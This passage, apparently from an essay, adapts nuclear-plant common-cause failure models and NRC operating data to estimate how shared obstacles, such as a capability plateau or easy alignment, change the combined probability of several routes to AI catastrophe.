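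The limit rules out inconsistent estimates but does little to narrow the range of c. If the most likely route has a 20% chance, c can be anything from 0 to 0.8, so the total for six routes at 20% each ranges from 74% down to 20%.

The result also depends on whether a route's 20% is conditional on very capable AI being built. Many people would give the figure on that assumption. It then already excludes the plateau, so the corresponding 80% is r, not q. With c = 0.4, the chance of catastrophe is then 0.6 × (1 − 0.8⁶), or 44%, instead of 55%.

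### A defeater that lets some routes through

The discussion so far has assumed that the defeater blocks every route. A halt in AI progress might instead stop most routes but not all. The binomial failure rate model allows for this. In Vesely's version, which *Estimators for the binomial failures rate common-cause model* analyses, random shocks hit a group of components, and each component has the same chance of failing in a shock. Components can also fail without a shock.

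For routes, the "shock" is that the defeater holds. Suppose it holds with probability 0.5 and, if it does, blocks each route with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Its chance of blocking any given route is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, the same as for the certain blocker with c = 0.4. To keep each route's total chance of being blocked at 80%, the chance of separate blocking must again be two thirds.

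If the defeater holds, each route stays open with probability 0.067, because the defeater must miss it (0.2) and its separate obstacles must also fail (one third). The probability that all six are blocked is then 0.933⁶ = 0.66. If the defeater doesn't hold, that probability is 0.088, as before. The average of the two is 0.374, so the chance of catastrophe is 63%, against 55% with the certain blocker.

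Both calculations fit the sentence "there is a 50% chance of a plateau, and it would be 80% effective". If the plateau has an 80% chance of blocking all the routes at once and otherwise blocks none, then c = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and the answer is 55%. If it has an 80% chance of blocking each route separately, the answer is 63%. The gap between the two answers widens as the list of routes grows.

| Number of routes | Independent routes | Certain blocker, c = 0.4 | Defeater that holds half the time and blocks each route 80% of the time |
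|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 74% | 55% | 63% |
| 20 | 99% | 60% | 87% |
| 50 | nearly 100% | 60% | 98% |

The last column has no ceiling, because each extra route is another one the defeater might fail to block. Even if the defeater blocked each route 99% of the time, the ceiling would disappear with enough routes, although the effect would barely show in a list of six.

How worrying this is depends on whether the leaks are independent. Fifty routes made by splitting six would not have fifty separate chances of getting through. Leaks through a plateau are not independent either, because a plateau too high to stop one route is also too high to stop every route that needs less capability. The binomial model therefore probably overstates how fast the ceiling disappears for a plateau. It fits better where a defeater depends on many separate acts of enforcement, as a ban on certain research might.

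### Routes that differ in danger

The routes on a real list would not all be at 20%. To allow for this, each route gets its own blocking probability, qᵢ, and its own rᵢ = (qᵢ − c)/(1 − c), and the product of the six rᵢ replaces r⁶ in the formula.

Six routes with chances of 40%, 30%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 10% also average 20%. The chance of catastrophe is 76% if they are independent and 56% with c = 0.4, both within two points of the figures for equal routes. But c cannot exceed 0.6, because the most likely route is blocked only 60% of the time. At c = 0.6 the chance of catastrophe is 40%, twice the 20% for equal routes at their maximum c. The total can never be lower than the chance of the most likely route, however strongly the routes depend on each other.

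Earthquake analysts often assume this extreme case. Korlapati and colleagues describe the practice of letting the weakest component represent a whole family of similar ones, as if all of them always failed together. They find that this can understate the chance that at least one fails when the others are nearly as weak. The equivalent for AI would be to estimate only the most dangerous route and ignore the rest. That is roughly right if one route is much more dangerous than the others, but it understates the risk if several are comparable and don't share all their obstacles.

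When routes have unequal probabilities, β also differs between them. With c = 0.4, it is 0.67 for the 40% route and 0.44 for the 10% routes. *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications* (Bäckström, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for non-identical pumps. The standard models start from one total failure probability, which such a group doesn't have. Its solution is the Basic Parametric Model, in which the analyst enters the probability of each size of joint failure directly. For routes, that amounts to estimating c itself.

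They also offer a shortcut that would mislead here. The analyst adds the shared failures but leaves each component's separate failure probability at its original total. In a plant this errs on the safe side, because it makes failures look slightly more common than they are. Among routes to catastrophe, a "failure" is a blocked route, so the shortcut makes the world look safer than it is. With c = 0.4 and each route still blocked 80% of the time for separate reasons, each route is blocked 88% of the time overall, and the chance of catastrophe comes out at 44% instead of the correct 55%.

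### Defeaters that block only some routes

Most conditions that could block a route to AI catastrophe would block only some of the routes, as alignment with the operators' intentions would. With six routes, there are 63 possible combinations of one or more routes, and in principle each needs its own probability.

The plant engineers' symmetry assumption doesn't suit routes to AI catastrophe. It implies that alignment is as likely to block misuse and competitive deployment together as to block two kinds of rogue AI together, which is implausible. Estimating a correlation for each pair of routes isn't enough either, because even knowing all 15 correlations exactly would not determine the chance that all six routes are blocked. For example, if three routes are each blocked half the time and every pair is independent, the chance that all three are blocked can be anything from 0 to 25%.

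A more practical approach is to name the defeaters and list the routes each one blocks. Rausand recommends this kind of explicit modelling for identifiable causes. Suppose that one defeater blocks routes 1 to 3, another blocks routes 4 to 6, and each holds with probability 0.4, independently of the other. Each route still has an 80% chance of being blocked overall. Each half of the list is blocked with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × (2/3)³ = 0.578, and both halves with probability 0.578² = 0.334. The chance of catastrophe is 67%, compared with 55% for a single defeater that covers all six routes.

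The height of a plateau determines how many routes it stops. If six routes can be ranked by the capability they need, a plateau can block the most demanding one, the top two, the top three and so on, which makes six possible combinations instead of 63. The calculation resembles the Reed–McCann procedure, which Korlapati and colleagues apply to pairs of components in an earthquake. They separate what the components share from what is particular to each, calculate the joint failure probability for every possible value of the shared part, and average the results.

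Suppose there is a 20% chance of an early plateau that blocks all six routes, a 20% chance of a later plateau that blocks only the three most demanding routes, and a 60% chance of no plateau that blocks any route. Each route again has a total blocking probability of 80%.

- With an early plateau, all six are blocked for certain.
- With a later plateau, the three easier routes have to be blocked separately. Each has a separate chance of 0.75, so the chance for all three is 0.42.
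- With no plateau, the three easier routes must again be blocked separately (0.42), and so must the three demanding ones, at two thirds each (0.30). Together that is 0.125.

The average, 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.42 + 0.6 × 0.125, is 0.36, so the chance of catastrophe is 64%. Without the later plateau, and with every route still at 80%, it would be 66%. If the later plateau blocked all six routes, it would be 55%. A defeater that covers half the routes therefore gives only about 15% of the benefit of one that covers them all, because the three routes it misses are enough for a catastrophe on their own.

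| Shared conditions (each route blocked 80% of the time in total) | Catastrophe, six routes | Ceiling as routes are added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 100% |
| Two defeaters, each covering half the routes, each with a 40% chance | 67% | 84% |
| Early plateau (20%) covers all, later plateau (20%) covers half | 64% | 80% |
| One defeater, 50% chance, blocks each route 80% of the time | 63% | 100% |
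| One defeater, 40% chance, covers all routes | 55% | 60% |

The ceiling is 1 minus the probability that the defeaters that hold cover every route on the list. The two half-defeaters both hold 16% of the time, so the ceiling is 84%. A single route that no defeater covers for certain removes the ceiling, so a critic who relies on the ceiling to answer the argument from many routes has to check the least demanding route first.

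### What one blocked route reveals about the rest

If people learned for certain that one route was blocked, they would have some reason to think the others were too, because the common-mode defeater might have blocked it. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the defeater holds, given that one route is blocked, is c/q. In the example with β = 0.5 this is 0.4/0.8, so the chance rises from 40% to 50%. This ratio always equals β, which Rausand also interprets as the probability that a failure has a common cause, given that the item has failed.

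The chance that all six routes are blocked rises in the same step from 45% to 57% (0.453/0.8). Part of that increase would occur without shared causes, because one fewer route remains uncertain. If the routes were independent, the chance would rise from 26% to 33%.

Plant engineers make the same calculation when they find a pump out of order, but for them it raises the estimated risk. The NRC raises the probability of common-cause failure when inspectors find a deficiency that could have affected all the redundant components, and in its experience this adjustment often accounts for much of the finding's assessed seriousness. The size of the adjustment should depend on why the pump failed. The software that Bäckström and colleagues describe lets the user treat the failure as affecting that pump alone, treat the whole group as failed, or, if the cause is unknown, use the conditional probability.

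The three settings also apply to routes. If something peculiar to the first route blocks it, such as a vaccine, the chance that the defeater holds stays at 40%, and the chance that the other five routes are blocked is 48%. If people learn that the defeater blocked the first route, the chance that the other five are blocked is 100%. If they don't know what blocked it, that chance is 57%.

Further blocked routes are weaker evidence of a shared cause than further failed pumps. For the three pumps with β = 0.05, a second failure makes a shared cause 97% likely, because two pumps would rarely fail separately on the same occasion. Bäckström and colleagues rely on this when they approximate the case of several failed components by assuming that one cause hit them all. Among routes, a second blocked route raises the chance that the defeater holds only to 60%, and even a fourth raises it only to 77%,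 because any route is blocked four times in five and several blocked routes are therefore likely anyway.

It is also unclear what would count as finding a route blocked. A pump that doesn't start has failed, but a route that hasn't yet led to catastrophe may still do so. A few years without catastrophe are weak evidence that a route is blocked if catastrophe was unlikely in those years anyway. Stronger evidence would have to be about the obstacle itself, such as a demonstration that some step in the route can't be carried out. Such evidence often shows why the route is blocked, and when it does, the 57% doesn't apply.

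### Whether β is still needed

The exact formula uses c, q and n directly, without β, which is just the ratio c/q. β is useful in plants because analysts can average it, or the alpha factors, over many kinds of equipment and apply the result to a pump whose own shared failures are too rare to count. There is no comparable data to average for routes to AI catastrophe. Using a β of 0.05 from pumps would mean assuming a 4% chance that some condition blocks every route, and pump data are no evidence for that.

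β can also mislead when opinions change. Rausand criticises the beta-factor model for holding the total failure rate constant, so that a reduction in β automatically increases the separate failures, which, he says, people often forget to correct. Suppose that rapid AI progress persuades someone to lower c from 0.4 to 0.2. If they lower β from 0.5 to 0.25 and leave q at 80%, the chance of catastrophe rises from 55% to 66%. But this assumes that each route's separate obstacles have become stronger, just enough to make up for the lost plateau. If the obstacles are what they were, with r at two thirds, each route's chance of being blocked falls to 73% and the chance of catastrophe rises to 73%.

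Rausand also describes a C-factor model, which defines the shared failures as a fraction of the separate ones, so that the total falls when the shared part does. For routes, it is simpler to estimate c, the probability that the defeater holds, and r, the probability that a route would be blocked without it, and then calculate q from them. The value of c usually expresses uncertainty about a single fact, such as where AI progress will stop, rather than how often something happens.

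β does have one use left, as a question that checks the other answers. One can ask somebody how likely a common-mode defeater would seem to them if they learned that a particular route was blocked. The answer is their β for that route, and multiplied by their q it should give their c. If they put c at 40%, q at 80% and then answer "about 20%", the product is 16%, and at least one of the three numbers has to change.

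## When the shared cause is an unknown fact

In the exact formula, c is the probability that one condition blocks every route. It can be either a frequency or a degree of belief. Floods strike some plants in some years, so with enough plants and years an engineer can count floods and estimate their frequency. But "alignment turns out to be easy" is either true or false for everybody. A person who puts it at 40% is reporting how sure they are, and there are no repeated cases to check that number against.

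Risk analysts call the first kind of uncertainty *aleatory* (due to chance) and the second *epistemic* (due to lack of knowledge). Helton, Johnson and colleagues use *epistemic* only for uncertainty about a quantity that has a fixed value the analyst doesn't know well. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees some way to reduce it with more data or a better model.

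The same quantity can be a matter of chance or an unknown fact, depending on the question. The NRC's lecture slides *Uncertainty and Uncertainties* give the example of a crack in a weld, whose growth depends on the copper content of the metal. Copper content varies by chance if the weld is picked at random, but for one particular weld it is a fact that somebody could in principle measure. Usually both kinds of uncertainty are present, as when engineers estimate the wind load on a building from limited records. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, describe this as "looking with imperfect glasses at a random reality".

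### Parts that share one unknown failure rate

Lack of knowledge can make the estimated failure probabilities of two components correlated even if nothing physical connects them. Suppose a plant has two identical valves in separate buildings, with separate crews and separate power, and an analyst estimates both failure probabilities from the same pooled records. If those records understate how often this type of valve fails, the analyst will underestimate the failure probability of both. Apostolakis and Kaplan described this effect, now called the *state-of-knowledge correlation*, in 1981. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) sets out how the NRC expects plants to handle it.

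The effect appears even with two possible values. Apostolakis's lecture slides *RPRA 5. Data Analysis* (2007) average a component's reliability over two failure rates, 0.01 with probability 0.4 and 0.001 with probability 0.6. If these are treated as probabilities of failing on demand, and two components share the same unknown probability, the expected number of double failures is 0.4 × 0.01² + 0.6 × 0.001², or 41 per million demands. Squaring the mean probability, 0.0046, gives only 21 per million, because it treats the two failures as independent.

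In general, if X is the unknown failure probability that the two components share, the chance that both fail is the mean of X², and

mean of X² = (mean of X)² + variance of X.

The error from multiplying means is exactly the variance, which measures the analyst's uncertainty about the failure probability. In Drouin and colleagues' example of two valves in parallel, the true figure is 2.7 times the product of the means. When a computer simulates the plant thousands of times, they recommend that it draw one failure probability per run and use it for every valve of that type, instead of drawing a new one for each valve.

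Analysts usually describe an uncertain failure rate with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve. Its width is given by the *error factor*, the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median. An error factor of 10 is wide but not unusual, and it corresponds to a standard deviation of σ = ln 10 / 1.645 = 1.40 on the logarithmic scale. For k components that share the rate, the true chance of joint failure exceeds the product of the means by a factor of

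exp(k(k − 1)σ²/2).

When identical parts share the same unknown failure probability, multiplying their mean probabilities understates the chance that they all fail together. Suppose the uncertainty is lognormal, with a median of 3 in 100,000 and a 95th percentile of 3 in 10,000, which gives a mean of 8 in 100,000. Multiplying means puts a triple failure at about once in 2 trillion demands, whereas the correct average is once in 5.5 billion. The understatement is a factor of e^1.96, or about 7, for two parts and e^5.88, or about 360, for three.

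The 360 should be treated with caution because it depends on the shape of the lognormal curve, which analysts chose largely for convenience. Half of that average comes from the possibility that the part fails more than about 1% of the time, which has a probability of one in 75,000 under that curve. Nobody has enough evidence about a pump's failure rate to check a probability that small. For parts that fail more often, with a median of 0.003, half of the average would come from failure probabilities above 1, which are impossible.

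In nuclear plants, the correction rarely matters much. *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), from EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, puts the increase in the estimated frequency of core damage at under 10% in several plant models, though it can be large for accidents that need two valves to rupture together. In the earlier three-pump example, separate failures of all three had a probability of 4.5 × 10⁻⁹, and even 360 times that is less than 4% of the 4.26 × 10⁻⁵ that came from shared causes. Physical dependence is so much larger that the analyst's ignorance has little effect on the total. Routes to AI catastrophe have no comparable term for physical dependence, and most of the dependence between them may come from facts that nobody knows yet.

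### The same algebra as a flood

Let X now be the probability that a given route is blocked, in whichever world turns out to be the real one. If the routes are independent once that world is settled, the chance that all n are blocked is the mean of Xⁿ. Suppose there are two possible worlds. In one, which has probability c, alignment is easy enough to block every route, so X is 1. In the other, X is r. The mean of Xⁿ is then

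c + (1 − c)rⁿ,

which is the exact formula for a shared shock. An average over possible worlds and an average over flooded and dry years are the same calculation, so the results from the previous section carry over, including the ceiling of 1 − c on the chance of catastrophe. A shared unknown, like a shared shock, lowers the danger from the routes if each route's own probability stays the same.

The probability of an unknown fact is harder to estimate than the frequency of a flood. If 100 plants had 10 floods between them in 20 years, the frequency would be about 0.005 per plant per year. There are no comparable events to count for "alignment is easy". Observing several routes doesn't help, because the same fact applies to all of them. Six blocked routes would be evidence about whether alignment is easy, but little evidence about how probable that was to begin with.

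Evidence can also weaken the dependence that comes from an unknown fact, and learning the fact removes it. More flood records improve the estimate of how often floods happen, but the next flood will still disable all the pumps in the room. In an example from Apostolakis's slides, five components run for 100 hours each without failing. Before the test, the failure rate has an error factor of 10, a mean of 0.008 per hour and a 95th percentile of 0.03. Afterwards, the mean is 0.0013 and the 95th percentile is 0.0037. By the same reasoning as above, the multiplier for a double failure falls from 7 to about 2.

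If researchers settled whether alignment is easy, the routes would be correlated only through whatever else they share. The correlation a person assigns between routes therefore depends partly on the current state of research, and it should change as research continues.

### Equal correlations, different answers

There can be more than two kinds of world. Alignment might be easy, fairly easy, hard or nearly impossible, and each route's chance of being blocked would vary accordingly. The NRC's slides take this approach to a coin whose probability of heads is unknown, averaging the usual formula for repeated tosses over every possible probability. If all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely, the chance of six heads in a row is 1 in 7, compared with 1 in 64 for a fair coin.

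A standard choice for modeling the routes' unknown blocking probability is the beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. Averaging over it gives the *beta-binomial* model. A comparison with a common-mode defeater can use six routes, each blocked with probability 0.8, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair. Learning that one route is blocked then raises the probability that any other is blocked from 80% to 90%.

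With a common-mode defeater, those two numbers give c = 2/3 and r = 0.4. The chance that all six routes are blocked is 2/3 + 1/3 × 0.4⁶ = 0.668, so the chance of catastrophe is 33%.

With the beta-binomial, they require a beta distribution with parameters 0.8 and 0.2. This puts a 59% chance on worlds where each route is blocked more than nine times in ten, a 17% chance on worlds where each is blocked less than half the time, and the rest in between. The chance that all six are blocked is

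0.8 × (1.8/2) × (2.8/3) × (3.8/4) × (4.8/5) × (5.8/6) = 0.592,

so the chance of catastrophe is 41%.

A third arrangement has the same two numbers. Suppose there is a 1 in 9 chance that the world is so bad that nothing blocks any route, and that otherwise each route independently has a 90% chance of being blocked. Here the unknown fact opens the routes together instead of closing them. The chance of catastrophe is 53%.

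| Number of routes | Independent | Common-mode defeater | Beta-binomial | Small chance that every route is open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| 3 | 49% | 31% | 33% | 35% |
| 6 | 74% | 33% | 41% | 53% |
| 20 | 99% | 33% | 53% | 89% |
| 50 | nearly 100% | 33% | 61% | over 99% |

With two routes, the three models agree because the correlation fixes everything about a pair. With more routes, their answers diverge, and only the common-mode defeater has a ceiling. For six equal routes that are independent within each world, 33% and 53% are the lowest and highest answers that a correlation of 0.5 allows. One correlation figure therefore leaves a range of 20 percentage points, even if the 0.5 and the 0.8 are correct.

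One way to tell these three models apart is to ask how likely the sixth route is to be blocked if the other five turn out to be. The probability is 99.7% under the common-mode defeater, 97% under the beta-binomial and 90% under the third model. The check at the end of the previous section, which asks how one blocked route would change somebody's mind, can't distinguish them because all three give the same probability that a second route is blocked. People may find the question about the sixth route hard to answer, but it is closer to what they disagree about than a correlation is.

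### The objection from deep uncertainty

This approach puts a probability on the unknown fact, and many people doubt that such a probability means much. The formula treats a 40% from flood records the same as a 40% from a hunch about alignment, though the hunch rests on very little data. Cases where people can't agree on the probabilities, or even on the right model, are usually called *deep uncertainty*. *Defining Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, an undated note on engineering practice, describes the view that ordinary probability suits chance, but that lack of knowledge may need a separate method that doesn't confuse ignorance with variation.

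Nuclear practice gives the objection some support. Analysts put probability distributions on failure rates. But Drouin and colleagues say that when experts disagree about which model is right, analysts don't typically give each model a weight, though they can. They usually try the alternatives and see whether the result changes. Whether alignment turns out to be easy looks more like a disagreement about which model is right than an uncertain failure rate.

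How much is lost by replacing an uncertain parameter with its average depends on the parameter. For fixed r, the chance of catastrophe, (1 − c)(1 − rⁿ), is linear in c, so only the average value of c matters when predicting a single outcome. With six routes and r at two thirds, someone who thinks c is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6 gets the same 55% as someone who is certain that c is 0.4. The first person should expect to change their mind more when evidence arrives.

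Uncertainty about r, however, does change the chance of catastrophe. If r is equally likely to be 1/2 or 5/6, its mean is still two thirds, but the chance of catastrophe falls from 55% to 49%. This is the state-of-knowledge correlation again, this time among the obstacles to each route. Those obstacles may be stronger or weaker than people think, and if they are all stronger or all weaker together, they are not independent.

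Using ranges answers the objection more directly. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (Troffaes, Walter and Kelly, 2013) replaces the single estimate of each alpha factor with a lower and an upper estimate, along with a parameter for how quickly new data should move them. This gives a lower and an upper value for every common-cause failure rate. The gap between them shows how little the analyst knows, which a single average would hide.

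A simpler version works for routes to AI catastrophe. If c is between 0.2 and 0.6 and r is between 0.5 and 0.8, the chance of catastrophe from six routes ranges from 30% to 79%. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about c. Moving c across its range with r at two thirds changes the result by 36 percentage points, compared with 15 for moving r across its range with c at 0.4.

A range this wide can still be enough to make a decision. According to the NRC's slides, a sensitivity analysis should show whether a plausible change in the inputs could lead to a different decision. Somebody who would support strict controls on AI at a 10% chance of catastrophe doesn't need to narrow the range of 30% to 79%, but somebody whose threshold is 50% does, and would do best to start with c.

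The reply has limits because the ends of a range are judgements too, and admitting every value that anyone might defend makes the range too wide to use. A range for c and r also doesn't cover routes that are missing from the list. Drouin and colleagues call this *completeness uncertainty*. Contributors to risk that nobody has recognised can't be calculated, so they turn to other protections for these, such as safety margins. The common-mode defeater might also fail to block a route that nobody has thought of, in which case 79% is not an upper limit.

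## What nuclear operating records show

Engineers can estimate common-cause failure rates in nuclear plants because they have recorded failures there for decades. In the early years there were few records, so analysts based these rates on expert judgement, as Pandey recounts. Statistical estimates came later, once utilities and regulators had collected enough data. Idaho National Laboratory now keeps the main American database for the NRC. Because common-cause failures are typically rare, several countries have also pooled their records since 1994 in an exchange that Chatri, Johanson and colleagues describe.

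People who estimate AI risk are in roughly the same position as those early analysts. Whether they could ever do better depends on what it takes to estimate a model parameter from generator failures, and on whether the same steps could be applied to blocked routes to AI catastrophe.

### Deciding what to count

Real events often fit the definition of a common-cause failure only partly. A generator may still run, but badly. A second pump may fail three weeks after the first, or two similar breakdowns may turn out to have unrelated causes.

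The NRC's coding guidelines handle this with weights between 0 and 1. Each part gets a *degradation value*, which is 1 if it failed completely, 0.5 if it could still do most of its job and 0.1 if it had only the beginnings of a fault. The whole event gets a *timing factor*, which falls from 1 as the gap between the failures grows, and a *shared-cause factor*, which falls from 1 as the analyst becomes less sure that the failures had the same cause.

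The definition of "failure" determines whether about a third of the shared events in the American data for 2006 to 2020 belong in the record. Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026), in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, report that 53 of the 164 events were "setpoint" events, in which a device had drifted outside its permitted tolerance. They argue that such an event doesn't belong in a failure database if the drift only breached a technical limit and the device would still have done its job.

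### The impact vector and the Maine Yankee diesels

Analysts summarise each event in an *impact vector*, a list of probabilities for how many parts the event disabled. For a group of three parts, the list has four entries, for zero, one, two and three failures. If a single cause clearly stopped two pumps out of three, the vector is (0, 0, 1, 0).

In August 1977 two diesel generators at the Maine Yankee nuclear plant failed to run because their radiators were plugged. A third generator's radiator was also plugged, but that generator had not failed. The standard coding gives a probability of 0.9 to the reading that the cause disabled two generators and 0.1 to the reading that it disabled three. The resulting vector, (0, 0, 0.9, 0.1), lists the probabilities of zero, one, two and three failures.

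The degradation values give the same numbers. The two failed generators each get 1, and the third, with its plugged radiator, gets 0.1. The chance that all three count as failed is 1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, and the chance that exactly two do is 1 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. The event therefore adds 0.9 to the national count of double failures and 0.1 to the count of triple failures, even though only two generators failed. Ten such events add as much to the triple count as one actual triple failure.

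If the analyst had judged the third generator to be half failed, the event would have added 0.5 to the count of triple failures, five times as much as it did. The difference matters because the triple term made up 99.8% of the chance of losing all three pumps in the earlier example.

If an analyst were only half sure that the Maine Yankee generators had failed for the same reason, the shared-cause counts would halve, to 0.45 for a double failure and 0.05 for a triple. The remaining half of the probability would go to the generators having failed separately. This would add 0.5 single failures for each of the two that stopped and 0.05 for the third, or 1.05 in total.

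### Applying one plant's event to another

A single plant has too few shared failures for estimates based on its own records alone, so analysts borrow events from the rest of the industry. They first ask whether an event could have happened at their plant. They then multiply its impact vector, which lists the probabilities that it was a single, double or triple failure, by two numbers. One adjusts for how strong the cause is at their plant, and the other for how strong the coupling factor is, meaning whatever makes the components fail together. Suppose a plant borrows the Maine Yankee event, and its radiator screens make plugging half as likely, but its generators are as alike as Maine Yankee's. The two numbers are 0.5 and 1, and the event enters that plant's data as 0.45 of a double failure and 0.05 of a triple.

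Analysts must then adjust for the size of the group. To apply the Maine Yankee event to a plant with two generators, they imagine removing one of the three at random. A triple failure becomes a double, and a double stays a double only if the generator removed was the working one, which happens one time in three. The event therefore becomes 0.9/3 + 0.1 = 0.4 of a double failure and 0.6 of a single one.

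Applying failure records from a small group of components to a larger group is harder than the reverse, because the records contain no data on the extra components. If a cause disabled both generators at a two-generator plant, the analyst has to guess the probability that it would have disabled a third. Wishart and colleagues list this step among the subjective choices that matter most when data are scarce. Anyone who adds a route to a list of routes to AI catastrophe must also guess whether the defeater would have blocked it.

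### From counts to alpha factors

With the vectors added up, the estimate is simple division. If nₖ is the number of events in which k parts failed, then

αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ).

If a set of records for groups of three generators contained 200 single failures and the Maine Yankee event, α₂ would be 0.9/201, or 0.45%, and α₃ would be 0.1/201, or 0.05%. Both estimates would depend on one event and one analyst's opinion of a dirty radiator.

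Analysts make such estimates more stable by starting with a *prior*, a distribution for the alpha factors based on wider industry experience, and updating it with the available records. The usual prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which has the same effect as adding earlier events to the new ones. For a group of two, Wishart and colleagues cite an industry prior for α₂ of 0.0205. If that prior had the weight of 50 events, it would be equivalent to about 1.03 double failures and 48.97 single ones.

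- A plant with 10 failures of its own, none of them double, would get an estimate of zero from its own counts. With the prior it gets 1.03/60, or 1.7%.
- A large group of plants with 500 failures, 5 of them double, would get 1.0% from its own counts and 6.03/550, or 1.1%, with the prior.

So the prior largely determines the answer when data are few and hardly matters when they are plentiful. Pandey favours a version called *empirical Bayes*, which derives the prior from the variation among plants and component groups. All these methods need data from other plants.

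### Sorting failures by cause

An ordinary alpha factor averages over every cause. The American nuclear industry objected to this when the NRC used alpha factors to judge particular incidents. If humidity stopped a pump, the chance that design errors spread to other pumps is irrelevant. In *Feasibility Study of Developing Alternative Common-Cause Failure Model for Event Assessment*, Ma, Knudsen and colleagues (2021) compared two replacements on the data available, the software required and ease of use. They preferred the one O'Connor developed with Mosleh, which estimates separate alpha factors for different causes.

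A *causal alpha factor* is the fraction of failure events from one cause that involve exactly k components. The ordinary alpha factor is the sum of the causal ones, each weighted by how common its cause is. O'Connor and Mosleh illustrate this with made-up counts for pairs of pumps.

| Cause | Share of pump failures | Chance that the failure involves both pumps | Contribution to α₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
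| Installation procedure | 15% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Maintenance | 35% | 3.0% | 1.1% |
| Environment | 50% | 5.7% | 2.8% |
| All causes | 100% | | 4.0% |

In one plant, pumps 1 and 2 share a maintenance crew and a room, so they are coupled through maintenance and environment, and their α₂ is 3.9%. Pumps 1 and 3 share only an installation procedure, and their α₂ is 0.1%, about 37 times lower. The ordinary model would give both pairs an α₂ of 4%.

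The example then covers a complete cooling system, in which two generators power the three pumps and one working pump is enough. The system fails about 1.7 times in 10,000 demands. Failures of both generators from a shared cause account for 72% of that rate, although only 2% of generator failure events involve both machines. Without shared causes, the system would fail about 0.5 times in 10,000 demands.

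Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the corresponding figures from real records in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*. They sort causes into five groups and compare each group's prior with the *generic* prior, which covers all causes together.

| Cause group | Examples | Prior alpha factors compared with the generic ones |
|---|---|---|
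| Environment | Heat, vibration, debris | Two to three times as high |
| Design | Design, manufacturing or installation errors | 40–80% higher |
| Human | Accidents, poor maintenance, bad procedures | Up to 25% lower |
| Component | Wear, faults inside the part | About 50% lower |
| Other | Unknown causes, failure of a neighbouring part | About 80% lower |

The ranking is plausible, since heat reaches everything in a room while a worn bearing usually affects one machine. The factors for particular equipment follow a similar but not identical pattern. For electric pumps that fail to start, for example, the generic α₂ is 1.07%, compared with 3.47% for environmental causes, 1.94% for human causes and 1.52% for design causes.

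Causal alpha factors are the closest thing in plant data to a measure of one defeater's strength. A defeater's protection depends on how likely it is to hold and on how many routes it blocks if it does. Earlier, the second part had to be assumed, for example as "blocks each route 80% of the time", but a causal alpha factor is an observed value for it. Suppose an inspection of 1,000 worlds with six routes each found that a technical plateau had blocked at least one route in 200 of them and all six in 150. The causal α₆ for plateaus would be 150/200, or 75%, and c would be 150/1,000, or 15%. The 75% alone would not give c, because it leaves out how often plateaus happen.

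### How well the cause data hold up

The highest causal alpha factors come from events that may not belong in the alpha-factor model. Wishart and colleagues single out "extreme environmental stress", such as debris that blocks a plant's water intake. They count 21 shared events and about 64 independent ones from 2006 to 2020 and give an α₂ of 0.219, ten times the average. Because these failures follow directly from a known outside event, Wishart and colleagues would model them explicitly instead of using an alpha factor, as analysts already do for fires and floods.

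Assigning one cause to each event is also difficult. Wishart and colleagues repeat an example from the NRC's coding guide, in which a pump fails because of high humidity. Maintenance staff had not sealed its control cabinet properly, and a steam leak then filled the room. The humidity is the immediate cause, but the leak and the bad seal were both necessary, and the database allows only one cause per event. Coders also don't always agree. In one shared event, the overall record lists a manufacturing error as the cause, while the record for one of the three failed parts lists wear.

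Some differences between causes may reflect how thoroughly analysts investigated each failure. Among events of unknown cause, Wishart and colleagues count 2 shared failures and about 438 independent ones. They suspect that analysts spend more time on shared failures and so usually find a cause for them. This would understate how often failures of unknown cause are shared and overstate it for known causes.

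Splitting the data by cause also leaves little data for each cause. Wishart and colleagues regard an alpha factor as undetermined if its error factor is above 20. About a quarter of the entries in the causal data set exceed that threshold, and 5% have an error factor above 10,000. Where a model needs an undetermined factor, they recommend estimating it another way, such as by asking experts, the method the field first used.

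Ma and colleagues also have reservations about causal alpha factors, which pool unlike components and use cause groups that often don't match the faults NRC inspectors are assessing. For now, they prefer separate priors for each type of equipment. Compared with the generic prior, these are 40–70% lower for pumps and generators, 20–100% higher for valves, and two to three times higher for strainers, which filter water. If types of plant equipment differ this much, there is little reason to expect a generic value to apply outside plants.

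### Fewer events to learn from

The number of events in the American record is also falling. Ma and colleagues give these counts, where a "complete" event is one that fully disabled the whole group.

| Period | Common-cause events | Events per year | Complete events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | 164 | 32.8 | 25 |
| 2002–2006 | 106 | 21.2 | 23 |
| 2007–2011 | 78 | 15.6 | 14 |
| 2012–2016 | 44 | 8.8 | 5 |
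| 2017–2020 (four years) | 13 | 3.3 | 2 |

The yearly rate of common-cause failures fell by a factor of ten, but this doesn't show that the parts have become less tightly coupled. An alpha factor is a fraction of all failures, so it would stay the same if single failures became rarer at the same pace.

Complete common-cause failures are now so rare that their rate is hard to estimate. The database records two in four years across all types of equipment, which is compatible with a long-run average of anything from about 0.2 to 7 per four years. The NRC bases its estimates on a moving 15-year window, and its next update, planned for 2026, will replace the data for 2006–2020 with data for 2011–2025. Ma and colleagues expect estimation to become steadily harder and think it may need a new method.

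Of the 405 events in the whole table, 69 (17%) were complete, so most shared causes in plants do not disable the entire group, even though its parts are nearly identical. This is only mild evidence against assuming that a shared obstacle would block every route to AI catastrophe, because an obstacle such as a plateau works very differently from a plugged radiator.

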